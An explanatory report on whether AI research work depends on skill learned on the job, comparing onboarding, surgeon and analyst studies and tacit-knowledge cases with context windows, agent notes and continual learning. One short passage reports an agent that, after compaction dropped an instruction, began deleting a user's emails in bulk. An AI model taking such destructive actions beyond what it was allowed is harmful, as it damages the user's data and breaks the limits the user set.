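# Which parts of AI research work depend on skill learned on the job

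## What the question is and how it can be tested

Machine learning researchers build AI systems and run experiments to find out how to improve them. They write code, track down faults, plan experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. AI systems now do part of this work, and the companies that make them intend to hand over more of it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for tracking this change, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028.

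People learn much of a technical job after they start it. *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (Ju, Sajnani and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 32 Microsoft developers who had just joined a new team, and with 15 managers. Citing earlier research, it says that many newcomers are unproductive for months and that settling in can take over half a year, even for someone who moves from another team in the same company. Interviewees in *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019) estimated that settling in takes two to six months, plus a month or more for people with little work experience.

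A deployed language model does not go through months of learning on the job. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, every session starts afresh, and only instruction files written by the user and the model's own notes carry knowledge from one session to the next. Yet Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 47 percent of developers used AI tools daily. This would be surprising if months on the job were what made a person useful, so either those months matter less than they seem to, or they matter for some parts of the work and hardly at all for others.

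### Frozen models and what they can pick up

A model's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training. A frozen model is one whose weights stay the same while people use it, which is usually the case between releases. Its context window holds the text it can take into account at one time, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are pieces of words.

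A frozen model can still improve at a task within a session. If a user pastes in three of a team's bug reports, the model can write a fourth in the same style. This is in-context learning, which doesn't change the weights. Continual learning means continuing to learn from experience after deployment without losing earlier abilities. In this report, it means doing so by changing the weights, unless stated otherwise. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) considered the lack of continual learning the fundamental problem with the models of the time.

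Developers choose to freeze models, and some firms already sell retraining instead. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the startup Trajectory lets customers connect an open model to their own applications, gathers data on how well it performs there and retrains it on that data. So a finding that a task requires learning on the job would be a reason to doubt that frozen models can do it well, but would not show what a retrained model could do.

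An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps, for example by running code and reading the output. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, notes and instructions. Unlike a plain chatbot, an agent can look for information it hasn't been given.

### What AI researchers do all day

The most detailed public description of the work comes from Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI based on hour-long interviews with eight researchers and engineers, four of whom had helped to develop large language models. They described a repeating cycle of forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it, and analysing the results. Smaller cycles of the same kind happen within each step. For example, a researcher who hits a bug or an unexpected number while building an experiment guesses at the cause and runs a small experiment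 to test the guess before returning to the main one.

Chan and colleagues use nearly the same four stages and roughly follow Owen in what they put in each. Both put writing and debugging code under "designing experiments". But the knowledge needed to write a program may come from a different source than the knowledge needed to plan a test, so the table regroups the work into five tasks.

| Task | What the interviewees described | Ease of automation, as Owen summed it up in 2024 |
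|---|---|---|
| Writing code | First working versions of an experiment; making mature code faster or fit for large scale | First versions easier; performance work unclear |
| Debugging | Reproducing an error, finding its cause, changing the code | Easier |
| Designing and running experiments | Detailed plans and priorities; scheduling jobs on a computing cluster; watching runs for failures | Planning and scheduling unclear; watching runs easier |
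| Interpreting results | Judging whether results bear out a hypothesis; reading examples; working out why a system behaves as it does | Harder |
| Choosing directions | Conceptual thinking, ideas for improvements, which problem to work on | Harder |

The table does not cover two activities. Six of the eight interviewees stressed communication, mostly informal talk within a project, and seven mentioned studying other people's work.

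The time a task takes does not match its importance. All eight described engineering and debugging as slow, and one put debugging, broadly defined, at about 70 percent of coding time. Six said that planning matters enormously because a badly chosen topic spoils all the work that follows, though planning seems to take few hours. An AI system could therefore take over most of a researcher's working day while the researcher still made the decisions that determine the value of the work.

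All eight researchers expected AI to take on coding and debugging before it took on forming hypotheses or analysing results. They disagreed about how fast this would happen. Two thought that within five years agents would build and run experiments from a plain description, two expected modest help with routine programming, and four expected something in between. One researcher said an agent that could carry out well-defined experiments would save 60 percent of their time, and another said it would save hours or days in a project of several months.

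That was in August 2024. By March 2026, Chan and colleagues cited Alphabet's figure that AI generates half of the new code at Google, and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. Both companies sell such tools, and the amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of how difficult that code is. Still, AI did take on coding first, as the interviewees expected, and it seems to have done so faster than most of them thought it would.

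A newer and larger set of interviews gives the same order. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a path on which AI first speeds up programming, then handles sub-tasks under human direction, then runs the whole research cycle. One thought that a model that was really good at coding would already be close to good at machine learning research. The group is not a cross-section of the field, because the interviewers invited 182 people and looked in particular for those who had written about self-improving AI.

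The reasons behind the 2024 forecast matter more here than the forecast. Owen lists five obstacles his interviewees saw: reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning, and novelty. Most of these concern ability. Something like missing experience appears only under novelty, where two researchers pointed out that parts of their work never reach a published paper. One spent much of their time on problems in large computing clusters, and the other had reverse-engineered the design of AI chips to write faster code for them. Owen left it open whether such undocumented detail is a serious obstacle.

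### A small experiment that goes wrong

One of Owen's interviewees wanted tests to cover work such as "tweaking the data mixture" and then evaluating the result. An invented example of this kind can illustrate the argument for all five tasks.

A team trains small language models to test ideas cheaply before paying for a large one. The training text is 10 percent program code, and the rest is web pages and books. A researcher raises the share of code to 20 percent, keeps the total amount of text the same, and trains a new small model. The team tests it on a benchmark, a fixed set of 1,000 school mathematics problems with known answers. It solves 380 problems, down from 410 for the old model.

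No program crashed or gave an error message. One of Owen's interviewees said that such cases, where code runs but gives wrong results, are much harder to debug than explicit errors, and that help with them is far more useful. The explanation might be a fault in the new code that mixes the text, a change in how the team runs the benchmark, or chance, since two runs of the same recipe rarely score exactly alike. Or the extra code in the training text might really hurt the model's mathematics, perhaps only at this small size.

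Sorting this out involves every task in the table. Somebody decided that the share of code was worth testing, and somebody wrote the change. Debugging is needed to rule out the faults, and further runs are needed to separate a real effect from chance. A person or a model has to decide what 30 lost problems mean and whether to spend another week on the idea. If an agent wrote the change, its report that the method failed could mean that the method was bad or that the agent built it badly, a doubt another interviewee raised about agents in general.

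The tasks also depend on one another. Two interviewees argued that researchers need to know the details of an implementation to understand its results. One of them said that in truly new work, writing the code oneself and keeping track of each decision is part of doing the research well. On that view, a researcher who delegates the mixing code loses some of the knowledge needed to explain the 380.

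### Four kinds of knowledge

The knowledge someone would need to get from 380 to the right explanation falls into four groups. This grouping is the report's own; the studies above classify tasks but not the knowledge they require.

General skill applies in any laboratory. It includes knowing how to write a program that samples text from several sources in fixed proportions, and knowing that repeated training runs differ by chance. People bring it from university and earlier jobs. A model has such skill in its weights if its training covered it.

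Written local knowledge consists of facts about one lab or codebase that somebody has recorded. Suppose the team's mixing program measures shares in documents instead of tokens, and somebody has noted this on a page of internal documentation. A person who has read the page will not assume the shares are in tokens, and neither should a model with the page in its context window.

Discoverable local knowledge is unrecorded, but people can find it within hours by running a test or asking a question. For example, a new batch of code may be full of duplicate files, which a count would show in an afternoon, or a colleague may have changed the wording of the benchmark's instructions last week and will mention it if asked. Ju and colleagues found that newcomers at Microsoft looked in the documentation first and went to the team when they didn't find an answer there. A frozen model can get this knowledge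 too, if it runs as an agent with permission to run such tests and a way to ask questions.

Accumulated judgement is what a person can do only after seeing many cases or slow outcomes, and cannot fully write down. In the example, it would be a sense of whether a loss of this size in the small model usually persists in the large one. People acquire it by watching many small results and later seeing how the large runs turned out. They can't get it from a document or an afternoon's test, so if frozen weights are a real handicap in research, the handicap should show up here first. It may not, because a model has read about far more experiments than any person, and some judgement from those may carry over to a lab it has never worked in.

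The borders between written facts, discoverable facts and judgement move. A discoverable fact becomes a written one once somebody documents the duplicate files, and an experienced colleague's rule of thumb can put a little judgement into writing. The months a new employee needs to learn the job are a poor measure of judgement, because an unknown part of that time goes into reading and asking questions.

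### Lack of experience or lack of ability

A model may fail to explain the 380 because it lacks experience of this lab, which exposure to the lab would fix, or because it lacks ability, in which case it would fail at the same problem in any lab. Three comparisons help to distinguish these causes.

One test is to give the same problem to a strong human newcomer. An able engineer from another company gets the same code, the same logs and one working day. If she finds the fault, finding it did not require months in the lab, and a model that failed with the same materials lacked something else. If she fails but a colleague with two years on the team finds it in an hour, local experience probably made the difference. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt used a version of this argument in a reply to Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. In June 2025, models did worse at independent software engineering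 than people given three hours. People can learn little about a job in three hours, so Greenblatt attributed the shortfall to the models' weakness as agents and to confusion, and guessed that the same was true of most useful tasks. Models have changed since, but the same argument can still be used. The test cannot separate the effect of local experience from that of the newcomer's years of general practice, and the longer it runs, the more she learns while taking it.

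A second comparison is to supply the documents. The tester puts the relevant internal pages into the model's context window and sets the problem again. If the model now succeeds, it was missing written local knowledge, and better notes would have worked as well as new weights. If it fails again, the cause is less clear, because the decisive fact may not be in any document, or the model may have the fact and fail to use it. One of Owen's interviewees insisted that the length of text a model can process is separate from its ability to use that text. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, a post for software engineers, adds that even a million-token window fills up, and that performance declines well before it is full. A careful tester therefore tries a short, hand-picked extract as well as the whole archive, and gives the same pages to the human newcomer.

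The last test is to watch whether performance rises over repeated cases. The tester sets twenty such puzzles from the same lab, in random order so that the later ones are no easier, and reveals the true cause after each. A person should improve over the series if there is anything to learn about the lab. A frozen model with no notes should stay level. If a frozen model that keeps notes improves as fast as the person, context gives the model what learning on the job gives people. If only a model retrained on the earlier cases keeps up with the person, the task needs continual learning. If nobody improves, that suggests the cases hold little useful local knowledge, or that twenty are too few for it to show.

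The comparisons are easier to run for coding than for choosing research directions. A coding error shows up within minutes, so a tester can collect hundreds of cases. It may take a year to learn whether a research direction was worth taking, and a lab makes few such choices. Chan and colleagues note that current benchmarks mainly measure software engineering and provide little evidence of how well models generate or rank research ideas. Evidence is therefore likely to be scarcest for the work that most plausibly depends on accumulated judgement.

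## What people learn in their first months in a job

Suppose a new engineer joins the team whose small model dropped from 410 solved problems to 380. Six months later she explains such drops much faster than in her first week, because she has learned three things. She knows facts about this workplace, for example that the mixing program counts documents, not tokens. She has working relationships with her colleagues, so she knows who maintains the benchmark and gets quick answers from him. She has also become a better researcher in general, as she would have in any lab.

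When someone moves to another company, they keep their general skill, but most of the facts they learned and the relationships they built at the old one lose their use. Researchers can therefore distinguish general skill from knowledge and relationships tied to one workplace by following people who change workplaces or work in two at once. They have done this with heart surgeons and stock analysts, and a sociologist has traced how physicists copied one another's equipment. None of these people trained language models. The closest comparison is with software developers, whose work leaves similar records.

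### How long newcomers keep improving

Developers settle into a new team within months, but mastery takes longer. Zhou and Mockus (2014), in *Mining Micro-practices from Operational Data*, cite their earlier finding that a developer took three years to become fluent at the central tasks of a big project. They think that much of what people learn on a project is "micro-practices", small habits of fixing bugs, testing or helping newcomers. Projects seldom write these down, or write them down wrongly, and people learn them by doing the work.

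One example is bug triage, the sorting of incoming error reports, at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Triagers have to decide which of Mozilla's more than 85 products each report concerns, and those products depend heavily on one another. Volunteers who were not developers filled in missing details as accurately as developers did, but they picked the wrong product 29 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for developers. Some of that gap may come from differences in knowledge of how Mozilla's products fit together. Some of it comes from differences in general skill, because finding the faulty product can mean following a stack trace, the list of functions that were running when a program crashed.

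The three-year figure also combines project knowledge with general programming experience, since a developer in her third year has more of both. The third-year data include only developers who stayed that long. If weak developers leave early, average performance rises even if no individual improves. If the best developers leave for better jobs, the average understates what people learn. Managers may also give central tasks to people they have come to trust, which depends more on relationships than on skill.

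Zhou and Mockus are themselves wary of such numbers. A count of saved changes can mislead because some developers save a change to the shared code only after testing it fully, while others save at every step. Zhou and Mockus also expect many published findings in software engineering to shrink or vanish as more data comes in.

Ease of contact with colleagues affects how long work takes, separately from skill. Zhou and Mockus cite research in which tasks spread over several sites took almost three times as long as tasks done in one place. Differences in skill are unlikely to explain a gap that large, though tasks that need several sites may also be harder to begin with.

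### Surgeons who work at two hospitals

*The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2003) uses the records of every patient in Pennsylvania who had a coronary bypass, an operation that routes blood around a blocked artery, in 1994 and 1995. The records cover more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals, and about 3 percent of the patients died in hospital. In an average quarter, about 30 percent of the surgeons worked at two or more hospitals. A surgeon brings the same general skill to each hospital, so that skill cannot explain why she does better at one of them.

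Their model predicts the probability p that a patient dies, using the surgeon's recent practice in that hospital and elsewhere:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a × H + b × E + controls

H is the number of bypasses the surgeon did at this hospital in the previous quarter, and E is the number at other hospitals. The controls include the patient's age and illnesses, and the earlier death rates of the surgeon and the hospital. The coefficients a and b should be equal if practice carries over fully from one hospital to another, and b should be zero if it doesn't carry over at all.

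Huckman and Pisano estimated a at −0.0106 and b at −0.0003. Ten more operations at a hospital were associated with about 10 percent lower odds of death there in the next quarter, while ten more elsewhere were associated with almost no change. The difference between a and b was significant at the 3 percent level. However, the margin of error for b extends nearly to a, so some carry-over between hospitals is possible.

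The gain from concentrating on one hospital was modest. Huckman and Pisano calculated that a surgeon of median quality who split operations 60 to 40 between two hospitals would cut the adjusted death rate from 3.00 to 2.68 percent by moving all operations to the main one. That would move the surgeon from the 50th to the 43rd percentile, where lower is better. A few surgeons had far larger gaps between hospitals. One lost about 1 patient in 143 at his main hospital and about 5 in 74 at another, where his death rate was still five times as high after adjustment for how ill the patients were. Huckman and Pisano chose him as a stark case, and with so few deaths, chance could account for much of the gap.

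They considered two explanations for why surgeons benefit more from practice at the same hospital than from practice elsewhere. One is that a surgeon who often works at a hospital gets to know its staff, equipment and routines, and practised surgical teams need few words. The other is that she becomes valuable to the hospital and may be able to demand its best nurses and anaesthetists. To separate familiarity from influence, they added each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations to the analysis as a measure of influence. The benefit of practice at the same hospital shrank by about a fifth but remained clear. However, the difference between that benefit and the benefit of practice elsewhere, on which their argument rests, was now significant only at the 13 percent level. The published version, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), still describes the evidence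 for familiarity as preliminary, in a passage quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist (2009).

Selection is also a problem here, because surgeons choose where to operate. A surgeon who gets on well with a hospital's staff from the first day may both do better there and send more patients there. Huckman and Pisano concede that they cannot distinguish this kind of good match from learning over time with their data. The study is therefore better evidence that surgeons' performance depends on the hospital than that they improved by learning how the hospital works. It also doesn't separate knowing facts about a hospital from having relationships with its staff, because the familiarity that helped could be with people, team structures or routines.

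### Analysts who change banks

Stock analysts study companies and advise investors on their shares. An analyst who changes banks usually keeps the same city, industry and customers, so little changes except the employer. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, followed 1,052 analysts at 78 investment banks in the United States from 1988 to 1996. All had appeared in *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual ranking, for which money managers score analysts on their earnings estimates, service, reports and other qualities. Of the people interviewed on Wall Street, 85 percent believed that an analyst's performance did not depend on the bank.

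Analysts' performance fell by about 20 percent on average after they moved to another bank and had not recovered five years later, although only 46 percent of them did poorly in the first year. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) compared types of move in *Can They Take It With Them?* and found the worst decline among analysts who went to weaker banks and those who moved without teammates. The decline lasted two years for moves between comparable banks. Analysts who moved to a stronger bank or brought teammates along had no significant decline.

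Much of the drop in the analysts' performance seems to come from lost resources, such as data, assistants and a good sales force. If the main loss were knowledge of the old bank's systems, which everyone who moves leaves behind, a move to a stronger bank should hurt performance as well. One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days trying to get information that an assistant at Merrill would have obtained in under an hour. The result for teams suggests that relationships with colleagues matter, though a team that leaves together may also bring its own assistants and salespeople. The two-year dip after moves between comparable banks is the study's closest measure of how long it takes to learn a new workplace.

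Analysts also do not move at random. According to IESE Business School's *Do they stay or do they go?* (2008), headhunters approach analysts almost as soon as they are ranked. If analysts tend to move just after an unusually good year, some of the fall would have happened anyway. Comparing them with ranked analysts who stayed corrects for part of this, but not for any extra luck the movers had that year. Many moved again, about 36 percent within three years and another 29 percent in the two years after that, so the five-year decline may include the effects of later moves.

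People probably also consider what they would lose by moving. Gao, Wang and Wu modelled the careers of bankers who advise on mergers. They estimate that skill gained at small specialist firms is less portable, and that bankers increasingly move to such firms as they gain experience. Analysts who expect to lose a lot by moving may stay, in which case the study of analysts would understate how much skill is tied to a bank. The analysts' ranking is a poll of customers, so a famous bank with energetic salespeople may win votes for an analyst whose work has not improved.

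### Why nobody built the laser from the articles

Studies of surgeons and analysts show that performance can depend on where people work, but not which knowledge fails to carry over to a new workplace. Part of the answer is what the physical chemist Michael Polanyi called "tacit knowledge" in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), the things people know how to do but do not or cannot put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins later watched scientists try to pass such knowledge on.

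In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a powerful new gas laser, the TEA laser, which worked at atmospheric pressure. Someone who had built the simple version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at five North American laboratories that had passed on the technique. None of them had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and many articles were available by then. The laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and staff who moved from one to another.

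In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explained one reason that attempts to build a laser failed. Anyone who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. People working from a circuit diagram, which is the same for both layouts, put the capacitor on the bench, and the wire to the electrode was then too long for the laser to work.

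Some of the missing knowledge would have been easy to put into words. One British laboratory lost perhaps six months and £2,000 trying to machine electrodes to an exact shape, while another filed them roughly from templates and an American one used aluminium banister rail. Both rough versions worked, so a single sentence from either laboratory would have saved the effort. Such details didn't spread because the laboratories were competing, and some answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The early articles also served mainly to claim priority. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it began by phoning the article's authors to check the measurements.

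The sample is small, and Collins found the laboratories by asking each one to name others, which could miss a group working from the literature without contact with the rest. He looked for such groups by sending a questionnaire to every British physics department and checking grant applications and citations, and found none. He also allowed that someone might build the laser from articles alone, or reinvent it. The result shows that written sources were not enough for these people in those years, when laboratories were rivals and kept some of their knowledge secret.

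*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes attempts to reproduce a Russian measurement. A team in Moscow had claimed for about 20 years that sapphire crystals vibrate for an extraordinarily long time after being struck, and no Western laboratory had been able to reproduce the result. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week. He returned for another week in 1999, and together they got a result close to the Russian one. A Glasgow physicist later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

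On the visits, they learned to keep adjusting the set-up for days before believing a poor result, and to pump out less air for trial runs, which halved the waiting time. They also learned to grease the thread that held the crystal, sometimes by rubbing it behind an ear. Not everyone's skin had suitable grease, so the laboratory notebook has entries such as "switched from George-grease back to Fred-grease".

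Collins used this case to distinguish five kinds of knowledge that people pass on through personal contact. The table adds invented counterparts from machine learning, which he did not discuss.

| Kind | Why a reader misses it | Example from physics | Possible counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert holds it back, or the journal has no room | A laboratory shows visitors only part of its laser | A company leaves its data mixture out of a paper |
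| Mismatched salience | The expert does not think to mention it, and the learner does not know to ask | How far to pump out the air for a trial run | The mixing program measures shares in documents |
| Ostensive | Someone has to point to it | How much grease is enough | Which odd-looking training curves are harmless |
| Unrecognised | The expert does it without knowing that it matters | Details of how the thread is clamped | A default setting that nobody has ever changed |
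| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how | Speaking one's native language | A sense of which small results will hold at large scale |

Collins saw no uncognised knowledge pass between Moscow and Glasgow, because both teams already had the general language of physics in common. The teams shared the missing knowledge in a few weeks of joint work, far less than the years in the developer and analyst studies. But it had to come from people with first-hand experience. In a 1985 book, quoted on a web page about his work, Collins wrote that nobody succeeded with the laser by learning from a "middle man" either.

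Some people doubt Collins's account. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial that retells the sapphire dispute, calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot". Collins himself expected some tacit knowledge to become explicit as scientists understood their methods better.

### What carries over to machine learning research

This evidence applies to AI research only by analogy. Even the evaluation group METR's trial of AI tools, which is relevant to writing code, studied experienced developers and did not follow people as they learned a codebase.

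The analogy with laboratory work is weakest where physical set-ups matter. A circuit diagram leaves out the length of the wire, but a training program is itself the apparatus, and anyone with access can read and run it. In the sapphire case, people learned the length of a thread or the strength of a vacuum only by watching each other. The equivalent details of a training run are mostly numbers in a settings file, which an agent can read on its first day. Run logs can also show how many attempts a result took. Collins wanted experimenters to publish this number so that others would know how long to keep trying.

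Zhou and Mockus argue that development work typically leaves digital records from which others can recover practices that nobody wrote down. They tried this on bug triage, where they helped to build a program that learned from past records to flag reports filed under the wrong product. It worked for Gnome, a desktop software project, but not well for Mozilla. They suspect this is because developers do most of the triage at Gnome, while volunteers do more of it at Mozilla. People can learn local habits from records, but what a program learns from one place may not work in another.

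A record also has to contain the fact in a form the reader can recognise. The settings file for the 20 percent mixture would show the number 20, but the reader would still have to suspect that it refers to documents. This is another case of mismatched salience, and it is why access to a lab's files is not enough to know how the lab works. Some work also leaves less detailed records, such as the work on cluster problems and chip designs that two of Owen's interviewees mentioned.

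Working relations carry over only partly to AI agents. A company can connect an agent to the team's chat and give it permissions on the first day that a new employee might wait weeks for. But the company cannot make busy people answer the agent, and the analysts' new colleagues sometimes withheld information out of resentment. Influence matters in AI labs too, because researchers compete for computing time as surgeons may compete for the best nurses.

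We can learn least from these studies about judgement that depends on slow outcomes. A surgeon learns within days whether a patient survived, and a laser either works or doesn't, but there is no such quick test of research taste, the skill of telling in advance which questions will be worth the work. Records also miss much of the talk that goes into research taste. A repository holds the recipe the team kept, but usually no trace of a plan that two researchers dropped after discussing it over lunch.

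## Whether context and notes can replace learning on the job

An agent that joins the team with the puzzling score of 380 can search all of the team's files on its first morning, which no new engineer could do. Six months later, an engineer who joined the same day has learned the job, but the agent's weights have not changed. Anything the agent has gained is text in its context window or in files it can open. It can match her only if what she learned can be written down and the agent uses that text well.

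### Four ways to give a frozen model local knowledge

The simplest way is to put documents straight into the context window. The team pastes in its internal pages, the mixing program and last month's run logs, and the model processes all of it before answering. The model gets the exact text, but space is limited, long inputs cost more, and the material is gone when the session ends. The journalist Timothy Lee writes in *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”* that developers try to stay well below the maximum length, partly because of the decline in performance that Osmani described. Anthropic's Amodei, quoted in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, suggested that the decline may occur because a company trains a model on shorter texts than it later has to handle.

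A team can instead leave the documents in files and let the model search them, so the archive can be any size. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* traces this method, retrieval-augmented generation, to Meta researchers in 2020, and chatbots that search the web use it. Collins's problem of mismatched salience remains, because retrieval depends on the model searching for the right things, and better search software doesn't fix that.

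An agent's notes carry knowledge from one session to the next, but they lack whatever the agent didn't think worth keeping, which often includes the evidence. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) follows an agent that stored everything it knew in a folder of scripts and notes while it played a series of unfamiliar games. Between tasks, it kept the rule it had learned but threw away the script that had established the rule. Stale notes then hurt its play on later tasks, although the researchers found a fix.

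A note about the team's data mixture could fail in a similar way. Suppose code files are nearly twice as long as the other documents. The mixing program counts documents, so to get 20 percent code by tokens, an agent calculates that it must enter 0.12 in the settings file, and it notes only the number. A month later, a colleague changes the program to count tokens. The note is now wrong, and later sessions can't check it because the agent didn't record the calculation.

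When a session grows too long, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary, a step developers call compaction. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, complained that Claude Code often undid an optimisation that he and the model had worked hard for, because the summary left out the reason for it. Lee describes a woman who asked her agent to suggest emails to delete but not to delete any. Compaction dropped the second instruction, and the agent began deleting her emails in bulk.

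### How much text six months would be

The Dwarkesh Podcast essay, which Patel published in mid-2026, considers fitting a new employee's first six months into the context window. The sum is easy to do roughly. Suppose the new engineer reads, hears and writes between 20,000 and 50,000 words on a working day, which at 250 words a minute is 80 to 200 minutes of steady reading. Six months have about 125 working days, and English text takes about four tokens for every three words:

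20,000 × 125 × 4/3 ≈ 3.3 million tokens

50,000 × 125 × 4/3 ≈ 8.3 million tokens

Lee puts the limit for leading models at around 1 million tokens and says it has barely moved in a couple of years, though Transformer mentions a Google model that took 2 million. So half a year of words would fill roughly three to eight windows of the usual size. She also takes in more than words. Patel estimates that an hour of video uses about 1 million tokens, so an hour-long recorded meeting would fill the window.

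The estimate also overstates the need because most of those words are useless a week later. If one in ten is worth keeping, six months' worth comes to between 330,000 and 830,000 tokens, which fits in context. But it is hard to choose the right tenth before knowing which facts will matter.

Long windows are expensive because of how these models work. For every token in the window, a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, stores two lists of numbers called a key and a value in each of its layers. It consults them each time it produces a new token. Engineers call this store the KV cache, and it is the model's working memory. Meta published the design of its model Llama 3 70B, so anyone can work out the size. The model has 80 layers, each layer has 8 sets of keys and values, each key or value in a set has 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes:

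80 layers × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

That is 320 KB per token, the figure Patel uses. Llama 3 70B cannot take in a million tokens, but a model built like it would need 320 to 330 GB of working memory to do so. Llama 3 70B's weights take up only 140 GB. Six months of the engineer's words would need 1.1 to 2.7 terabytes of fast memory for as long as the model is using them.

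The same million tokens take about 4 MB as a text file, so storing a lab's whole history costs almost nothing. The expense comes from having the model attend to all of it at once, which is why agents search files and keep notes. Engineers are also finding ways to shrink the cache, and Patel doesn't think model design is the main obstacle.

Patel draws a different lesson from the numbers. Llama 3 70B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and stores the result in 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, or about 0.075 bits per token. Its working memory, the cache, uses about 35 million times as much space per token. He argues that human learning is more like training the weights, because people compress experience into a few intuitions, and that this compression lets them apply it to new cases. But the ratio measures storage, and much of what the cache holds may be redundant, so the ratio doesn't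 show how much useful knowledge the weights or the cache contain.

### Patel's argument and the replies to it

Patel bases his view on his own work with language models. By June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy interview transcripts, pick out clips and help him write essays, and he rated them 5 out of 10 at these jobs. It bothered him that the models did not improve, however much he rewrote their instructions, whereas his human editors got better by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked.

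Patel compared relying on notes to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom makes one attempt and has to leave at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play. Nobody learns the instrument this way, however good the notes get. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, in any white-collar work.

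The saxophone example applies less well to research than to music. Playing the saxophone depends on breath and finger control, which are hard to describe in notes, and the students in the example are beginners. A model starts work in a lab with a lot of general skill, and most of what happens in machine learning research is already text and numbers. Patel expected written summaries to work better in software engineering for this reason.

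Lee offers a closer comparison, an employer who gets a different temporary worker every week. Each one is already trained in the profession, reads what the others left on Monday morning, and writes up the work for the next at the end of the week. They need to learn only what is particular to this job. Lee still doubts that an AI scientist could work that way, because of what he calls implicit knowledge, which is much the same as Polanyi's tacit knowledge.

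Lee's evidence is an unpublished essay he wrote in 2012 about a theft of maple syrup. When he pasted five paragraphs of it into ChatGPT, the model guessed two other writers. After four more paragraphs it named Lee with some confidence, but it could give no specific reason. The weights evidently encoded knowledge of his style that the model couldn't put into words, and so couldn't write in a note. People build such knowledge all day, but Lee argues that models build it only in training, so an AI scientist has no reliable way to get it from its own experiments.

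One of Patel's own experiences counts against the strongest version of the claim that context can't replace learning on the job. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first few suggestions were bad and he rewrote them himself. With his versions in the context window, its suggestions for the next paragraph became good. The model had picked up some of his taste from examples, without anyone putting it into rules. He regretted that this disappeared when the session ended. A team could therefore save the cases themselves, such as twenty small experiments and what later happened at large scale, as well as the lessons it draws from them.

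Greenblatt agreed with much of Patel's June essay but not with its claim that retraining is fundamentally different from the way people learn. He thought people learn mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do much the same by changing a model's weights according to how well its attempts score. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own work and at learning a lot from each example, but he saw both as differences of degree. He expected simple retraining to be enough for Patel's podcast chores. He also thought AI would probably fully automate AI research before it matched the best people at learning efficiently from experience.

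Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress*, noted that AI companies were paying for training exercises in skills such as browsing the web and building financial models in Excel. He argued that this training would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job, and that human-level AI was not close if they weren't. Some people answered that the companies only needed an automated AI researcher, which would then solve the learning problem. Patel found it implausible that such a researcher could succeed without the basic learning ability of a child.

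That essay also has his best example from laboratory work. A biologist told him and an AI researcher that she spent time deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point, because each lab prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build a training process for every small task in every lab. He argued that human workers are valuable because they pick up a hundred such things a day from a few remarks and their own mistakes. He expected AI to need another five to ten years to learn like that.

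A machine learning team also has to learn which oddities are harmless in its particular set-up, such as strange-looking training curves that don't indicate a problem. How much this matters for automating research depends on how often such cases decide a result, and on whether a model could learn to tell harmless curves from worrying ones from a handful of labelled examples in its context window. Patel's essay-writing session suggests that learning from context might sometimes be enough.

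Others thought continual learning was a smaller problem than it looked. According to Transformer, Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that it was "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI called the subject a distraction that researchers find irresistible. He expected simply scaling up existing systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, but describes its training method as an untested sketch. These are forecasts, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in Amodei being right.

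Notes also have practical advantages. People can read and correct them, a company can give the same notes to a thousand agents at once, and they outlast the model. Lee quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's remark that "your agent is just its files", meaning that a user can swap in a newer model and keep everything the agent has stored. Knowledge trained into one model's weights doesn't transfer as easily to its successor, and companies now replace their models every few months.

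### What happens when agents keep their experience

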